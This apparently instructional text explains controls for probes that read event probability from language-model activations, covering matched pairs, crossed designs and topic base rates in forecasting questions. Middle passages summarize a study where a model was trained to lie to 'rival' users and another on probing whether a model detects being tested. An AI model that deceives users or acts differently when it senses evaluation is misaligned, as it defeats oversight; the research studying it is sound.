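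A random-direction baseline keeps the trained model but replaces the probe's weights with a random vector w. The researcher computes w·h for every event, uses the training set only to decide which end of the scale means "yes", and records the held-out AUROC. Repeating this with a few hundred random vectors shows how well an arbitrary direction does. In the simplest case, it should do badly. Suppose events that happen and events that don't are 4 standard deviations apart along one direction, and the activations spread equally in all 4,096 dimensions. The best direction then has an AUROC of about 0.998. A random direction typically captures only 1/√4096, or 1/64, of the separation, for an AUROC of about 0.52.

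Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. The reasoning-state study rescaled every entry before training, partly to stop a few high-variance entries from dominating the probe. If topic or template lies along such entries, many random directions will partly capture it and score well above 0.52. Such scores would suggest that the two groups of events differ in some large and obvious way, which would make a trained probe's high score less impressive. But beating random directions is a weak test, since they involve almost no fitting. A probe trained on shuffled labels better shows how high a fitted probe can score by luck.

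Random vectors also provide a baseline for judging how stable a probe's direction is. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.02 in size, where 1 means identical. The reasoning-state study trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and for Llama the least similar pair of the five had a median cosine of 0.82. This is far more agreement than unrelated directions would show, though some of it comes from overlapping training data. Stability doesn't show that a probe detects event probability, because a probe that responded only to the word "likely" could be just as stable.

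## What do matched pairs and crossed designs show?

Shuffled labels and control tasks leave the sentences unchanged, so a probe that relies on a single word can pass both. Matched pairs and crossed designs control the sentences. The two sentences in a matched pair describe events of different probability but are otherwise as similar as possible, for example "Someone chilled a drink using ice" and "Someone chilled a drink using snow". In a crossed design, each level of event probability occurs equally often with each level of a correlate, so the correlate doesn't help a probe predict the probability. Both methods control only for differences that the researcher anticipated. If likely and unlikely events always differ in some other way, no later analysis of the same data can separate that difference from probability.

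### How a difference vector works

A researcher runs the language model on each member of a pair separately and records the activations at the same layer and token. The final full stop is a common choice, because by then the model has read the whole sentence. If r⁺ is the activation vector for the more likely event in pair i and r⁻ the vector for the less likely one, then

v(i) = r⁺(i) − r⁻(i), and v̄ = (v(1) + … + v(n))/n.

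The average, v̄, is the difference vector. To classify a new pair, the researcher computes the projection r·v̄ for each member and predicts that the member with the larger projection describes the more likely event. Random guessing would be right half the time.

Here is a small example with invented activations of only two entries each:

| Event | More likely | Less likely | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
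| Chilling a drink | ice (5, 3) | snow (4, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Baking a cake | oven (2, 6) | air fryer (1, 5) | (1, 1) |
| Washing hair | shampoo (7, 2) | detergent (6, −1) | (1, 3) |

The difference vector is (1, 2). For a new event, smashing a pumpkin, the activations are (3, 4) for a hammer and (4, 2) for a boulder. Their projections onto the difference vector are 3 + 8 = 11 and 4 + 4 = 8, so the method correctly picks the hammer.

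The vector orders all four pairs correctly, but it couldn't label single sentences, because the air fryer and ice sentences both have a projection of 11 although one is the unlikely member of its pair and the other the likely member. Comparing within a pair cancels whatever the topic adds to both projections. This protects the score from base rates, but a forecaster needs a readout for one event at a time, so the AUROC over single sentences is worth reporting alongside the accuracy over pairs.

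A logistic regression trained on the same sentences may find a different direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, examined this for probes that decode whether factual statements are true. Suppose the activations represent truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that partly overlaps with it. If the feature is equally common among true and false statements, the difference between the two group means points along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts away from it to reduce interference from the feature. With equal spread in the two groups and plenty of data, it finds the direction

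Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻),

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the group means and Σ is the covariance within the groups. The tilt helps to classify statements like those in training. On the larger models, the plain difference in means transferred to new datasets about as well as logistic regression did. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) likewise distinguishes a direction that separates two groups from one along which an activation has to move to become its opposite. A high classification score supports only the first reading.

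### What the subtraction leaves in

In a simplified picture, the activation for each sentence is the sum of a part that the pair shares, a part for the event's likelihood, and a part for the word that differs. Subtraction removes the shared part. If t is the effect of likelihood and w⁺ and w⁻ are the effects of the two words, then

v(i) = t + w⁺(i) − w⁻(i).

Averaging removes much of the rest, but only if it varies randomly from pair to pair. Over 70 pairs, random word effects shrink by a factor of √70, or about 8.4. If the likely word is also the more common one in most pairs, v̄ keeps a word-frequency component no matter how many pairs are averaged. Consistent differences in concreteness ("ice" is a physical substance, unlike "yesterday") and association ("ice" often occurs near "chilled") also remain in v̄.

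Using every word in both roles removes the effects of the words themselves:

| | using ice | using fire |
|---|---|---|
| Someone chilled a drink | likely | unlikely |
| Someone cooked a stew | unlikely | likely |

A probe that adds a score for the activity to a score for the word can't get all four sentences right, because it would have to score "ice" above "fire" for the drink sentences and "fire" above "ice" for the stew sentences. A probe that does get all four right must use information about the combination of activity and word. However, it could still be relying on word association, since "chilled" often appears with "ice" in ordinary text, just as "cooked" does with "fire".

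Another method is to reorder the same words. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" can't differ in word frequency, concreteness or how often the words occur together. But reordering changes who does what, so a probe that detected only whether the subject is alive would classify this pair correctly without any information about likelihood. Adding pairs such as "The laptop annoyed the teacher" and "The teacher annoyed the laptop", where the more likely sentence has the inanimate subject, would cross likelihood with animacy and expose such a probe.

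### Why no analysis can separate aliased properties

Suppose that in every training pair, the likely event involves a physical object and the unlikely one an abstract noun. Labeling the sentences by likelihood (1 for likely, 0 for unlikely) then gives the same labels as labeling them by concreteness (1 for a physical object, 0 for an abstract noun). Training depends only on the activations and the labels, so it produces the same probe in both cases, and that probe could equally be called a likelihood probe or a concreteness probe. More training data of the same kind or a different type of probe wouldn't separate the two properties. Permutation tests, selectivity and scores on held-out sentences of the same kind wouldn't either, because they start from the same labels.

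*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with probes for truth. The system prompt states a secret bit, and a user claiming to be either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model's task is to tell allies the true bit and rivals the opposite one. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be decoding either. On rival trials, the two are always opposite, so if the probe's AUROC for the true bit is a, its AUROC for the prescribed answer is exactly 1 − a.

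One of the models was Gemma-2-9B, which Jayabahu had trained by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals in every test trial. Probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, so they ranked nearly every pair of trials in the wrong order. The activations still encoded the true bit, since probes trained to predict it on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations. The first probes had learned something that matched the true bit only when the user was an ally.

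Aliasing doesn't determine which of the two properties a probe will follow. In two other models, which gave every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, probes trained on ally trials still ranked rival trials mostly by the truth, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In another experiment, two probes for the same model both had perfect accuracy on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Perfect validation accuracy therefore didn't show which property either probe would follow when the two differed.

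The experiment is limited evidence for the remedy. The probes trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, 700 against 350, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the successful probe may be reading a copy of the prompt. In a harder version, where the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 of an instructed Gemma model and then rose to 1.000. A stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying, although this model lied to rivals in only about half of the trials in one run.

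Few datasets alias two properties perfectly, but even partial aliasing can leave few items that distinguish them. In the invented news items from the discussion of shuffled labels, the correlation between the word "likely" and the outcome is 0.8, and only 20 of the 200 items can show whether a probe follows the word or the outcome. In a crossed version, with 50 items for each of the four combinations of word and outcome, the correlation is zero and 100 items can show this.

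### What crossing adds

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, show how crossed data separate two directions that one-sided data merge. They decoded whether factual statements are true, and crossed truth with negation by adding "not" to each statement. Earlier truth probes trained on affirmative statements had failed on negated ones. Their model of an activation is

a = μ + τ·t(G) + τ·p·t(P),

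where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t(G) runs from false to true in both kinds of statement, while t(P) reverses under negation.

If all the statements are affirmative, p is always 1 and the formula reduces to μ + τ·(t(G) + t(P)), so the data determine only the sum of the two directions. Including negated statements also determines their difference. In a balanced dataset, subtracting the mean for false statements from the mean for true ones gives 2(t(G) + t(P)) for affirmative statements and 2(t(G) − t(P)) for negated ones. Adding these and dividing by 4 gives t(G). Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions by least squares. In the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 model, t(G) separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 over both kinds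 of statement. On held-out topics, t(P) had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones.

The behaviour of t(P) is a reason to report a separate score for each part of a crossed design. A readout that is perfect on one half and reversed on the other might average about 0.5 and appear to carry no information. An average of 0.75 could come from a readout that is moderately good throughout or from one that is perfect on half of the cases and at chance on the rest.

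Researchers don't have to identify a correlate in advance if they can change the sentences in a way that reverses its correlation with truth. For true and false statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the log probability of the text. For the same statements with "not", it was −0.63. They suggest that a probe trained on the plain statements might be detecting close association, as between Beijing and China, which correlates with truth in the plain statements and with falsehood in the negated ones. Training on both sets improved transfer to other datasets, mainly to other negated statements. Combining "larger than" and "smaller than" statements also helped, even though most of the test sets didn't involve comparisons.

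*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used a crossed design to study a different property, whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from ordinary use. Test questions usually have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, and user requests are informal, so the study also included conversational test items and user requests rewritten as exam questions. Each entry below is the percentage of prompts that a probe at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B classified as a test.

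| Probe trained on | Formal tests | Informal tests | Informal requests | Requests in exam format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal tests and informal requests | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four groups | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The first probe is almost perfect on the kinds of prompt it was trained on, but the other two columns show that it classifies prompts by format. The second probe gets all four groups right. This is weaker evidence that it detects testing than it seems, because both groups of user requests came from one collection of chat transcripts and neither group of tests did. A probe that recognised the collection's typical subject matter could get the same results. The second probe had also seen examples from all four groups in training. Crossing format with context ruled out format as an explanation, but whether a prompt came from that collection still perfectly predicted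 its label.

### Four kinds of event

The most thorough use of matched pairs near event probability is the work of Lepori and colleagues, who decoded plausibility category. Their pairs come from Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, who wrote 70 descriptions of everyday activities and completed each one in four ways:

| Activity | Probable | Improbable | Impossible | Inconceivable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
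| Chilling a drink using | ice | snow | fire | yesterday |
| Baking a cake inside | an oven | an air fryer | a freezer | a sigh |
| Washing your hair with | shampoo | detergent | a rainbow | applause |

Improbable events are possible but uncommon. Impossible events break a law of nature. Inconceivable events make no sense in any world, because their descriptions use an abstract noun where the activity requires a physical object.

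Lepori and colleagues studied eleven models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, ranging from the smallest GPT-2 to a 13-billion-parameter OLMo. In each model, they computed a separate difference vector for each of the six pairs of categories, using activations at the final full stop. They chose the layer by five-fold cross-validation, building the vector from four fifths of the sentence pairs and testing it on the rest, and used the middle one of any tied layers. They then rebuilt the vector at that layer from all the sentence pairs and tested it on three other datasets.

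They compared the vectors with three baselines. The first picked the sentence with the higher text probability as the more plausible one. The second replaced the difference vector with one of the first three principal components of the activations on encyclopedia text, which are the directions in which those activations vary most. The third used random directions. They selected the principal components and random directions by the same cross-validation as the difference vectors, so the difference vectors couldn't do better merely by having more layers to choose from.

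The test datasets break some of the regularities in the original pairs. One includes events that are impossible for biological reasons, such as being born with two wings. Another, by Kauf and colleagues, reorders sentences so that, for example, the teacher and the laptop swap places. In the third, word association conflicts with plausibility. "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is inconceivable even though its words are closely associated, while the same sentence with "traveler" is only improbable. In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the difference vectors worked reliably on both the reordered and the misleadingly associated pairs. Text probability worked on the reordered pairs but was systematically higher for the wrong sentence when association was misleading, a weakness that Michaelov and colleagues had also studied. The principal components worked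 well on the misleadingly associated pairs but not on the reordered ones.

All six smaller models did worse, with mixed results. Text probability distinguished probable from inconceivable sentences better than the difference vectors did. The vectors came from sentences in which an abstract noun replaces a physical one, while in the test sentences an object did something only a person can do. Lepori and colleagues conclude that no single direction in the small models reliably covers both kinds of nonsense. This makes the larger models' success more impressive, because a vector that responded only to abstract nouns would have failed there too.

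### Hours, days and years

Lepori and colleagues also compared the vectors with human judgements. They projected each sentence onto three vectors (probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable) and trained a logistic regression to predict from these three numbers how people had categorised it. For comparison, they trained another regression on text probability. In one dataset, adults had judged whether an event was possible. These examples are for Gemma-2-9B:

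| Event | People answering "possible" | Predicted from difference vectors | Predicted from text probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The last three sentences differ in a single word, and "hours", "days" and "years" are all common units of time. The predictions from the difference vectors fall steadily as the feat gets harder, while those from text probability hardly change and are higher for "days" than for "hours". However, these are selected examples, and the regression that converts projections into predictions was fitted to human answers about other sentences. The predictions also estimate the share of people who consider an event possible,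 not its probability. For example, about half of the participants thought that someone could stay awake for five days, but presumably none of them thought that half of all people do.

In an exploratory study, Lepori and colleagues correlated the projections with ratings of the sentences. Projections on the probable–improbable vector correlated strongly with rated likelihood and less strongly with the other ratings. The improbable–impossible vector was harder to interpret because it correlated with likelihood, ease of imagining, grammaticality and whether the sentence made sense. The impossible–inconceivable vector correlated with ease of imagining and with mentions of physical objects and places.

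The strong correlation with likelihood has a weakness that the comparison conceals. The likelihood ratings are for the same sentences from which Lepori and colleagues built the vectors, while most of the other ratings are for a separate set of 2,000 sentences. A difference vector fits its own pairs too well, because each pair contributes to the average:

v(i)·v̄ = |v(i)|²/n + (sum of v(i)·v(j) over the other pairs)/n.

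The first term is always positive. If the 70 differences were pure noise (random vectors of equal length in 4,096 dimensions), the second term would typically be about 13% as large as the first, so the vector would still order almost all of its own 70 pairs correctly. The cross-validation and the new datasets show that the real vectors contain much more than noise, but the correlation with likelihood would be more convincing on sentences that weren't used to build the vectors.

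### Do the vectors track likelihood?

Hu and colleagues collected the data that best test this by asking 50 people to rate how likely someone is to do each thing, on a slider from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged 92.2 for probable events, 45.6 for improbable ones, 5.0 for impossible ones and 4.2 for inconceivable ones, and the last two were statistically indistinguishable. A vector that separates impossible from inconceivable events must therefore reflect something other than likelihood as people rate it.

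The order in which the distinctions appear supports this. Lepori and colleagues found that small models, early layers and early training first separate inconceivable events from all the others. The next distinctions to emerge were probable from impossible, probable from improbable, and improbable from impossible. These three follow the gaps in average ratings, largest first (about 87, 47 and 41 points). But impossible and inconceivable events differ by less than 1 point, so that distinction should have come last if likelihood were all that mattered. Models probably use something other than likelihood to detect nonsense.

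The tests with misleading pairs don't settle the matter for the probable–improbable vector, which comes closest to event probability. As Lepori and colleagues describe them, the reordered and misleadingly associated pairs each include an inconceivable sentence, so these tests did not cover that vector.

Word frequency also remains a possible correlate. Lepori and colleagues chose the sentences partly because of an estimate that all four categories are about equally frequent in text. But when Hu and colleagues counted the completions ("an oven", "a sigh") in a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens, the inconceivable ones were more common than the rest. In a study of text probability, this works against the expected result, since common words tend to get higher probabilities. A difference vector, however, could still reflect the association between frequent words and less plausible sentences. Hu and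 colleagues considered using each completion in every category, but no activity makes "inside a sigh" conceivable. A study of event probability could avoid this problem by using only possible events, both likely and unlikely, and swapping completions freely between them.

Categories are also a poor substitute for graded probabilities. When 149 people sorted the events themselves, they agreed with the intended label in 96% of cases for probable events but only 55% for improbable ones, such as baking a cake in an air fryer. In most of the remaining improbable cases, they called the event probable. A vector could order every pair of categories correctly and still give the same score to a 60% event and a 90% one. Testing for this requires pairs with known probabilities. For example, if a bag holds 9 red marbles and 1 blue one, the chance of drawing red is 0.9 and the chance of drawing blue is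 0.1. Swapping the colours gives two more sentences with the same words and reversed probabilities, and changing the counts to 6 and 4 gives a smaller gap. The colour drawn and the order of the numbers are then both unrelated to the probability. A vector that passes this test might still fail on other subjects, such as interest rates.

### A checklist for building pairs

1. Change one word or phrase, keep its position and number of tokens the same, and read the activations at a later token that both sentences share. Marks and Tegmark found that activations at the last word sometimes grouped statements by the word itself, for example all those ending in "China", whether or not they were true.
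2. Use each word in both a likely and an unlikely sentence. Where that isn't possible, include enough pairs in which the correlate points the wrong way, and report the accuracy on them separately.
3. Get a number for how likely each event is, from ratings, outcomes or calculation, and check that the gap within each pair is as large as intended.
4. Compare the two groups on word frequency, concreteness, length and text probability, then try to tell them apart without the language model. *Excess Separability* (2026), which probes for signs that a model saw a test's questions in training, requires the strongest classifier that surface differences allow, in addition to a control with random labels. If such a classifier reaches 90% on the pairs, a probe's 90% means little.
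5. Inspect sentences that a language model wrote or rewrote. Some of the exam questions that Devbunova generated from user requests came with answers already filled in. Before she removed these, the format-reading probe misclassified 55–70% of the questions as tests, compared with 94–95% afterwards, so the flaw had partly hidden the problem.
6. Test the finished vector on pairs that somebody else built by a different rule.

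### Keeping pairs together

Both members of a pair belong in the same set, either training or test. Splitting them can give a good probe a low score. Suppose the ice sentence is in the training set, with the label "likely", and the snow sentence is in the test set. A probe that has partly memorised the drink-chilling event will wrongly give the snow sentence a high readout. If every pair were split this way, a probe that relied only on memorised events would get every test sentence wrong. Splitting paraphrases, by contrast, inflates the score because they share a label.

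Counterbalancing links sentence pairs into larger groups. "Ice" appears in both the drink sentences and the stew sentences, so all four should stay in the same data split. If the same word appears in many such groups, the researcher can hold out words as well as events, to check that the probe hasn't learned a fixed score for each word. The researcher has to choose the layer using only the training pairs.

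Researchers should also calculate uncertainty from pairs. Seventy pairs contain 140 sentences but give only 70 comparisons. If the vector gets 80% of these right, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points. For a permutation test, the researcher swaps the labels within randomly chosen pairs, which reverses the sign of those differences, and rebuilds the vector after each shuffle. Every shuffled dataset then has one sentence labelled likely and one labelled unlikely per event, like the original.

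## Could the probe be reading the base rate of a topic or question template?

The two sentences in a matched pair share a topic, so a probe can't use the topic's base rate to tell them apart. Forecasting questions rarely come in matched pairs. Their topic and wording are often strong clues to how they will resolve, and a probe trained on outcomes can use those clues without learning anything about the particular event.

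### How often different kinds of question resolve "yes"

ForecastBench, a benchmark for forecasters, releases 500 new yes/no questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The rest fill in a fixed template from a database, such as a record of armed conflicts or share prices. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, calculated how often questions from the database templates resolve "yes":

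| Question template | Resolved "yes" |
|---|---|
| Will a country have over ten times its recent average of some type of conflict event? | 0% |
| Will a country have more than its recent average? | 23% |
| Will a vaccine exist for a given disease? | 0% |
| Will a chess player's rating be at least 1% higher? | 1% |
| Will a chess player's world ranking be as high or higher? | 68% |
| Will a swimmer still hold a world record? | 99% |
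| Will an economic indicator have risen? | 42% |
| Will a share price be higher? | 58% |
| Will it be warmer at a French weather station? | 56% |

The form of a question can matter as much as its subject. Both chess templates are about leading players, but a rating gain of 1% within a few months is very rare, while a rating will be "as high or higher" if nothing changes. In a question of the form "Will Y exceed N?", the gap between N and Y's current value can largely determine the answer.

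Murphy also used these rates as forecasts, ignoring which disease, player or country a question was about. They scored 58.3 on a scale of 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Murphy's full system, a language model with web search and other tools, scored 62.7. These correspond to Brier scores of about 0.174 and 0.139, while a constant forecast of 0.5 gets 0.25. The rates alone achieve more than two-thirds of the full system's improvement over a constant 0.5. The rates may have had a slight advantage, because Murphy describes them in one place as coming from all ForecastBench questions, which would include the test questions.

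Questions that people write for forecasting platforms tend to resolve "no". In Murphy's two samples of them, 14% and 11% resolved "yes". *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports a rate of about 30% for the platform Metaculus and a similar rate for its own machine-written questions.

The base rate for questions of the form "Will X happen before this date?" can come purely from how a researcher collected them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", from a set of questions that had resolved by January 2024. This question could only have resolved by then if the answer was "yes", because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2036. At least 3.8% of the set had resolved early like this. A probe could get such questions right from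 the distant deadline alone. Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping only questions that could already have resolved to any of their possible answers.

Questions written from news articles, by contrast, lean toward "yes", because news mostly reports things that happened. One set that Paleka and colleagues examined includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. A sensible forecaster would say no, but the question exists because an article reported the event. In a set like this, a very specific question is likely to resolve "yes" whatever its topic.

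Base rates also change over time. Murphy's samples date from 26 October and 9 November 2025, with 20 questions per database on each date. Between the two dates, the share of "yes" answers fell from 95% to 80% for the temperature questions and rose from 20% to 45% for share prices. Temperatures at the French stations rise and fall together (the average correlation between two stations is 0.93), so one unusually cold day can determine the answers to most of the 20 questions. A base rate from such a sample is much less certain than one from 20 unrelated events.

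### What a topic alone can score

Take again two topics with 50 questions each, where 80% of questions on one and 20% on the other resolve "yes". A predictor that knows only the topic returns 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second. There are 50 × 50 = 2,500 ways to pair an event that happened with one that didn't:

- In 1,600 pairs (40 × 40), the event that happened belongs to the 80% topic and the other to the 20% topic, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
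- In 100 pairs (10 × 10), it is the other way round, and the predictor ranks them wrongly.
- In 800 pairs, both events belong to the same topic and get the same readout. Each tie counts as half correct.

The AUROC is (1,600 + 400)/2,500, or 0.80. Within each topic, every pair is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 0.16, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 0.5.

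The improvement of 0.09 is the variance of the base rates, since each is 0.3 from the average and 0.3² is 0.09. For any number of topics, a forecaster that gives each question its topic's true base rate beats the best constant forecast by the variance of those rates across questions.

In the Polymarket comparison by Li and colleagues, the four Claude models' stated forecasts beat the constant forecast's Brier score by 0.024 to 0.033 on questions after the training cutoffs. The larger Qwen model's score was statistically indistinguishable from the constant forecast's. A forecaster who knew only each topic's base rate would match the Claude models if those rates had a standard deviation of about 15 to 18 percentage points. For example, if half the questions had a base rate of 15% and the other half 49%, this forecaster would score about 0.189. The template base rates in ForecastBench vary much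 more than this.

Li and colleagues also report scores by category. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sports, where lower is better. This gap could reflect different base rates rather than more skill at weather, because a constant forecast for each category would get the same scores if about 15% of the weather questions and 27% of the sports questions resolved "yes". Each category needs its own constant forecast for comparison.

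The models' errors were also more alike after the cutoffs, with the average correlation between two models' squared errors rising from 0.42 to 0.62. Li and colleagues consider this consistent with a shared strategy of hedging towards base rates. That is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for a particular strategy, because any sensible forecasters will make large errors on the same surprising events.

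### Predicting from the topic and template

The most direct control is a predictor that uses only a question's topic and template. The researcher groups questions by these labels and uses the share of "yes" answers in each group's training data as the forecast for its test questions. The researcher then compares the score of these forecasts with the probe's score on the same questions. Pulling the share towards the overall average helps for groups with few training questions. The control requires little more work than labelling the groups.

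The rates should come from the right period as well as from the training set. A predictor that used October's 20% "yes" rate for share-price questions would have a Brier score of 0.31 in November, when 45% resolved "yes" (0.45 × 0.8² + 0.55 × 0.2²). Always forecasting 0.5 would score better, at 0.25, so beating the October predictor would mean little.

If a probe only matches the predictor, its score is no evidence that it reads more than base rates. If it does better, it might still be using groups the researcher didn't label. For example, Murphy's conflict questions cover places as different as Venezuela and Antarctica, and a probe could learn which places rarely have riots.

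A classifier trained on question text can find patterns that nobody has labelled. Paleka and colleagues trained one using DeBERTa, a language model from 2021, and gave it no news or other background. They balanced the yes/no outcomes so that a constant answer would be right half the time, and tested the classifier on questions from a later period than those it was trained on. It was 55% accurate on Metaculus questions and 59% on those from Manifold, another forecasting platform. On one set of news-based questions, accuracy reached 80%. The paper describes these as yes/no questions in one place and as four-option questions in another, so chance was either 50% or 25%. Either way, the wording predicted the answer much better than it did on the two platforms.

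Paleka and colleagues believe that the classifier found only easy shortcuts. Some of its accuracy might instead reflect general knowledge from its original training, such as how slowly laws change. A probe that does no better than the classifier may therefore still be reading something relevant to likelihood, but its score is not evidence that it is reading a forecast that requires the larger model.

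### Scoring within groups

Another control keeps the trained probe and changes only the scoring. To calculate AUROC within groups, the researcher counts only pairs in which both events belong to the same group. In the example, 800 of the 2,500 pairs do, so

overall AUROC = 0.32 × (AUROC within topics) + 0.68 × (AUROC between topics).

For the topic-only predictor, the overall AUROC is 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.94, or 0.80. A second probe that ranks events between topics equally well, but also has some information about individual events, might have a within-topic AUROC of 0.60. Its overall AUROC would be only 0.83. With more topics, the overall AUROC is even less sensitive to ranking within topics. With 20 equally sized topics and balanced outcomes, only 5% of pairs lie within a topic, so going from random to perfect ranking within topics would raise the overall AUROC by 0.025.

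The drawback is that far fewer pairs count, and a group whose events all have the same outcome supplies none. Murphy's samples contain 40 questions from Wikipedia pages. All 20 on vaccines and all 10 on chess ratings resolved "no", and all 5 on swimming records resolved "yes". Of the 5 on chess rankings, 4 resolved "yes". The AUROC within templates therefore depends on four pairs, all involving the same "no".

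Even when both outcomes are present, the estimate can be imprecise. For the two topics of 50 questions, a probe that guessed at random within topics would get an AUROC of 0.5 on average, with a 95% margin of about ±0.14, so 0.60 would be consistent with chance. Shuffling labels within each group gives a p-value for this comparison with chance.

Scoring a probe within each topic doesn't control for differences between question templates in that topic. ForecastBench has two templates for armed conflict. The one containing the phrase "ten times" has a "yes" rate of 0%, and the other has a rate of 23%. Suppose there are 100 questions from each, and a probe detects only that phrase. All 23 "yes" questions come from the second template, so each ranks above the 100 "ten times" questions and ties with the 77 "no" questions from its own template. The probe's AUROC within the topic is then (100 + 77/2)/177,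 or 0.78.

Grouping by each combination of topic and template solves this, but leaves smaller groups. It also shows that a few templates dominate some topics. In a breakdown of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, 3,220 of the 3,353 questions on security and defence come from the conflict database, so a result for that topic is mostly a result for two templates.

### Holding out topics, templates and events

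Holding out whole topics prevents a probe from learning their base rates from its training labels, but it makes the training set smaller and less varied. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the activations might contain event probability in a form that the probe couldn't learn from the remaining topics.

Questions about the same event need to stay together too, because a "yes" to "Will Cardinal A become pope?" makes the answer to "Will Cardinal B become pope?" a "no". In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) tested whether models forecast a Polymarket question better when they accurately recall similar past questions, excluding past questions from the same event. They also compared four models on the same questions, which cancels anything that makes a question equally easy for all of them, including its topic and template. Better recall of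 similar questions still went with smaller forecast errors, while recall of randomly chosen or dissimilar questions didn't show the same relationship. The study used stated forecasts, but both precautions would work for probes.

A probe tested on held-out topics can still rely on template base rates if the same templates occur in training. "Will X happen before 1 October?" can be about an election or an interest rate, and the probe may have learned that such questions usually resolve "no". To rule this out, the researcher can test only on questions whose topic and template are both new. With five topics crossed with five templates, holding out one of each leaves 16 of the 25 combinations for training and one for testing. The researcher has to leave out the other eight because they share either the topic or the template with the test questions. Repeating this for all 25 combinations gets every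 question tested, but requires training 25 probes.

ForecastBench's database questions don't allow such a design, because most of their templates fit only one topic. The template about whether a swimming record still stands, for example, can't be used for vaccines. Holding out the vaccine questions therefore removes both a topic and its template, and if the probe then does badly, the result doesn't show whether it had relied on the topic or the template.

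A probe can also pass this control by reading base rates that the language model has learned. The model may have learned from its training text that vaccines take years to develop and that swimming records seldom fall. If its activations represent both facts in the same way as the odds of an election result, a probe trained only on elections could rank swimming questions above vaccine questions. Its AUROC over the held-out topics would be high, even if it couldn't rank events within either topic. Scoring the probe within each topic as well would show whether it can.

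### Balancing outcomes and rewriting questions

Researchers can also remove base rates before training by balancing the outcomes within each group of questions. In the two-topic example, they would keep 10 events that happened and 10 that didn't from each topic. The topic then doesn't help predict the outcome, but only 40 of the 100 questions remain. If a share r of a group's questions resolve "yes", balancing keeps a fraction 2 × min(r, 1 − r) of the group. At the ForecastBench rates, this is 84% of the questions on economic indicators, 2% of those on chess ratings and none on vaccines. Giving the rarer outcome more weight keeps all the questions, but a few unusual cases can then dominate training.

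Balancing "yes" and "no" outcomes within a topic doesn't balance them within each template. Even if half of the remaining conflict questions resolve "yes", all of those that use the "ten times" template still resolve "no".

Balancing also changes what a readout means. Suppose a probe trained on balanced topics gives an event a readout of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. These odds assume that half of the topic's events happen. To get the probability in the original data, the researcher multiplies them by the topic's own odds:

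odds of the event = odds from the balanced readout × r/(1 − r).

In the topic with a 20% base rate, this gives odds of 4 × 0.25 = 1, or a probability of 50%. In the topic with an 80% base rate, it gives odds of 4 × 4 = 16, or about 94%. Without this correction, the probe would assign both events the same probability.

Researchers can control for templates by rewriting questions instead of discarding data. They could write the central bank question as "Will the bank cut its rate before 1 October?", "Will the bank's rate on 1 October be below today's?" and "Will the bank announce a lower rate by the end of September?" If every event appears in all three templates, the templates have the same base rate, so recognising the template doesn't help the probe predict the outcome. Comparing the three readouts for one event also shows how much the wording matters. If they range from 0.3 to 0.8, the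 wording is affecting them. The cause may be the language model, whose own estimate could change with the wording, or the probe.

The versions take work to write and check because a change in wording can change the answer. If the bank cut its rate and reversed the cut within the month, the first version would resolve "yes" and the second "no". Three versions of 100 questions still provide only 100 outcomes, and all versions of a question have to stay in the same data split. Rewriting also leaves the topic unchanged, so a probe that reads only the topic would give the same readout for every version. Negated versions, for which the correct probability is one minus the original, further test whether the readout behaves like a probability.

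### Probes that transfer between datasets

Testing a probe on a dataset that somebody else built changes the topics, the templates and much else at once. Three studies tested probes for truth or answer correctness this way, with mixed results.

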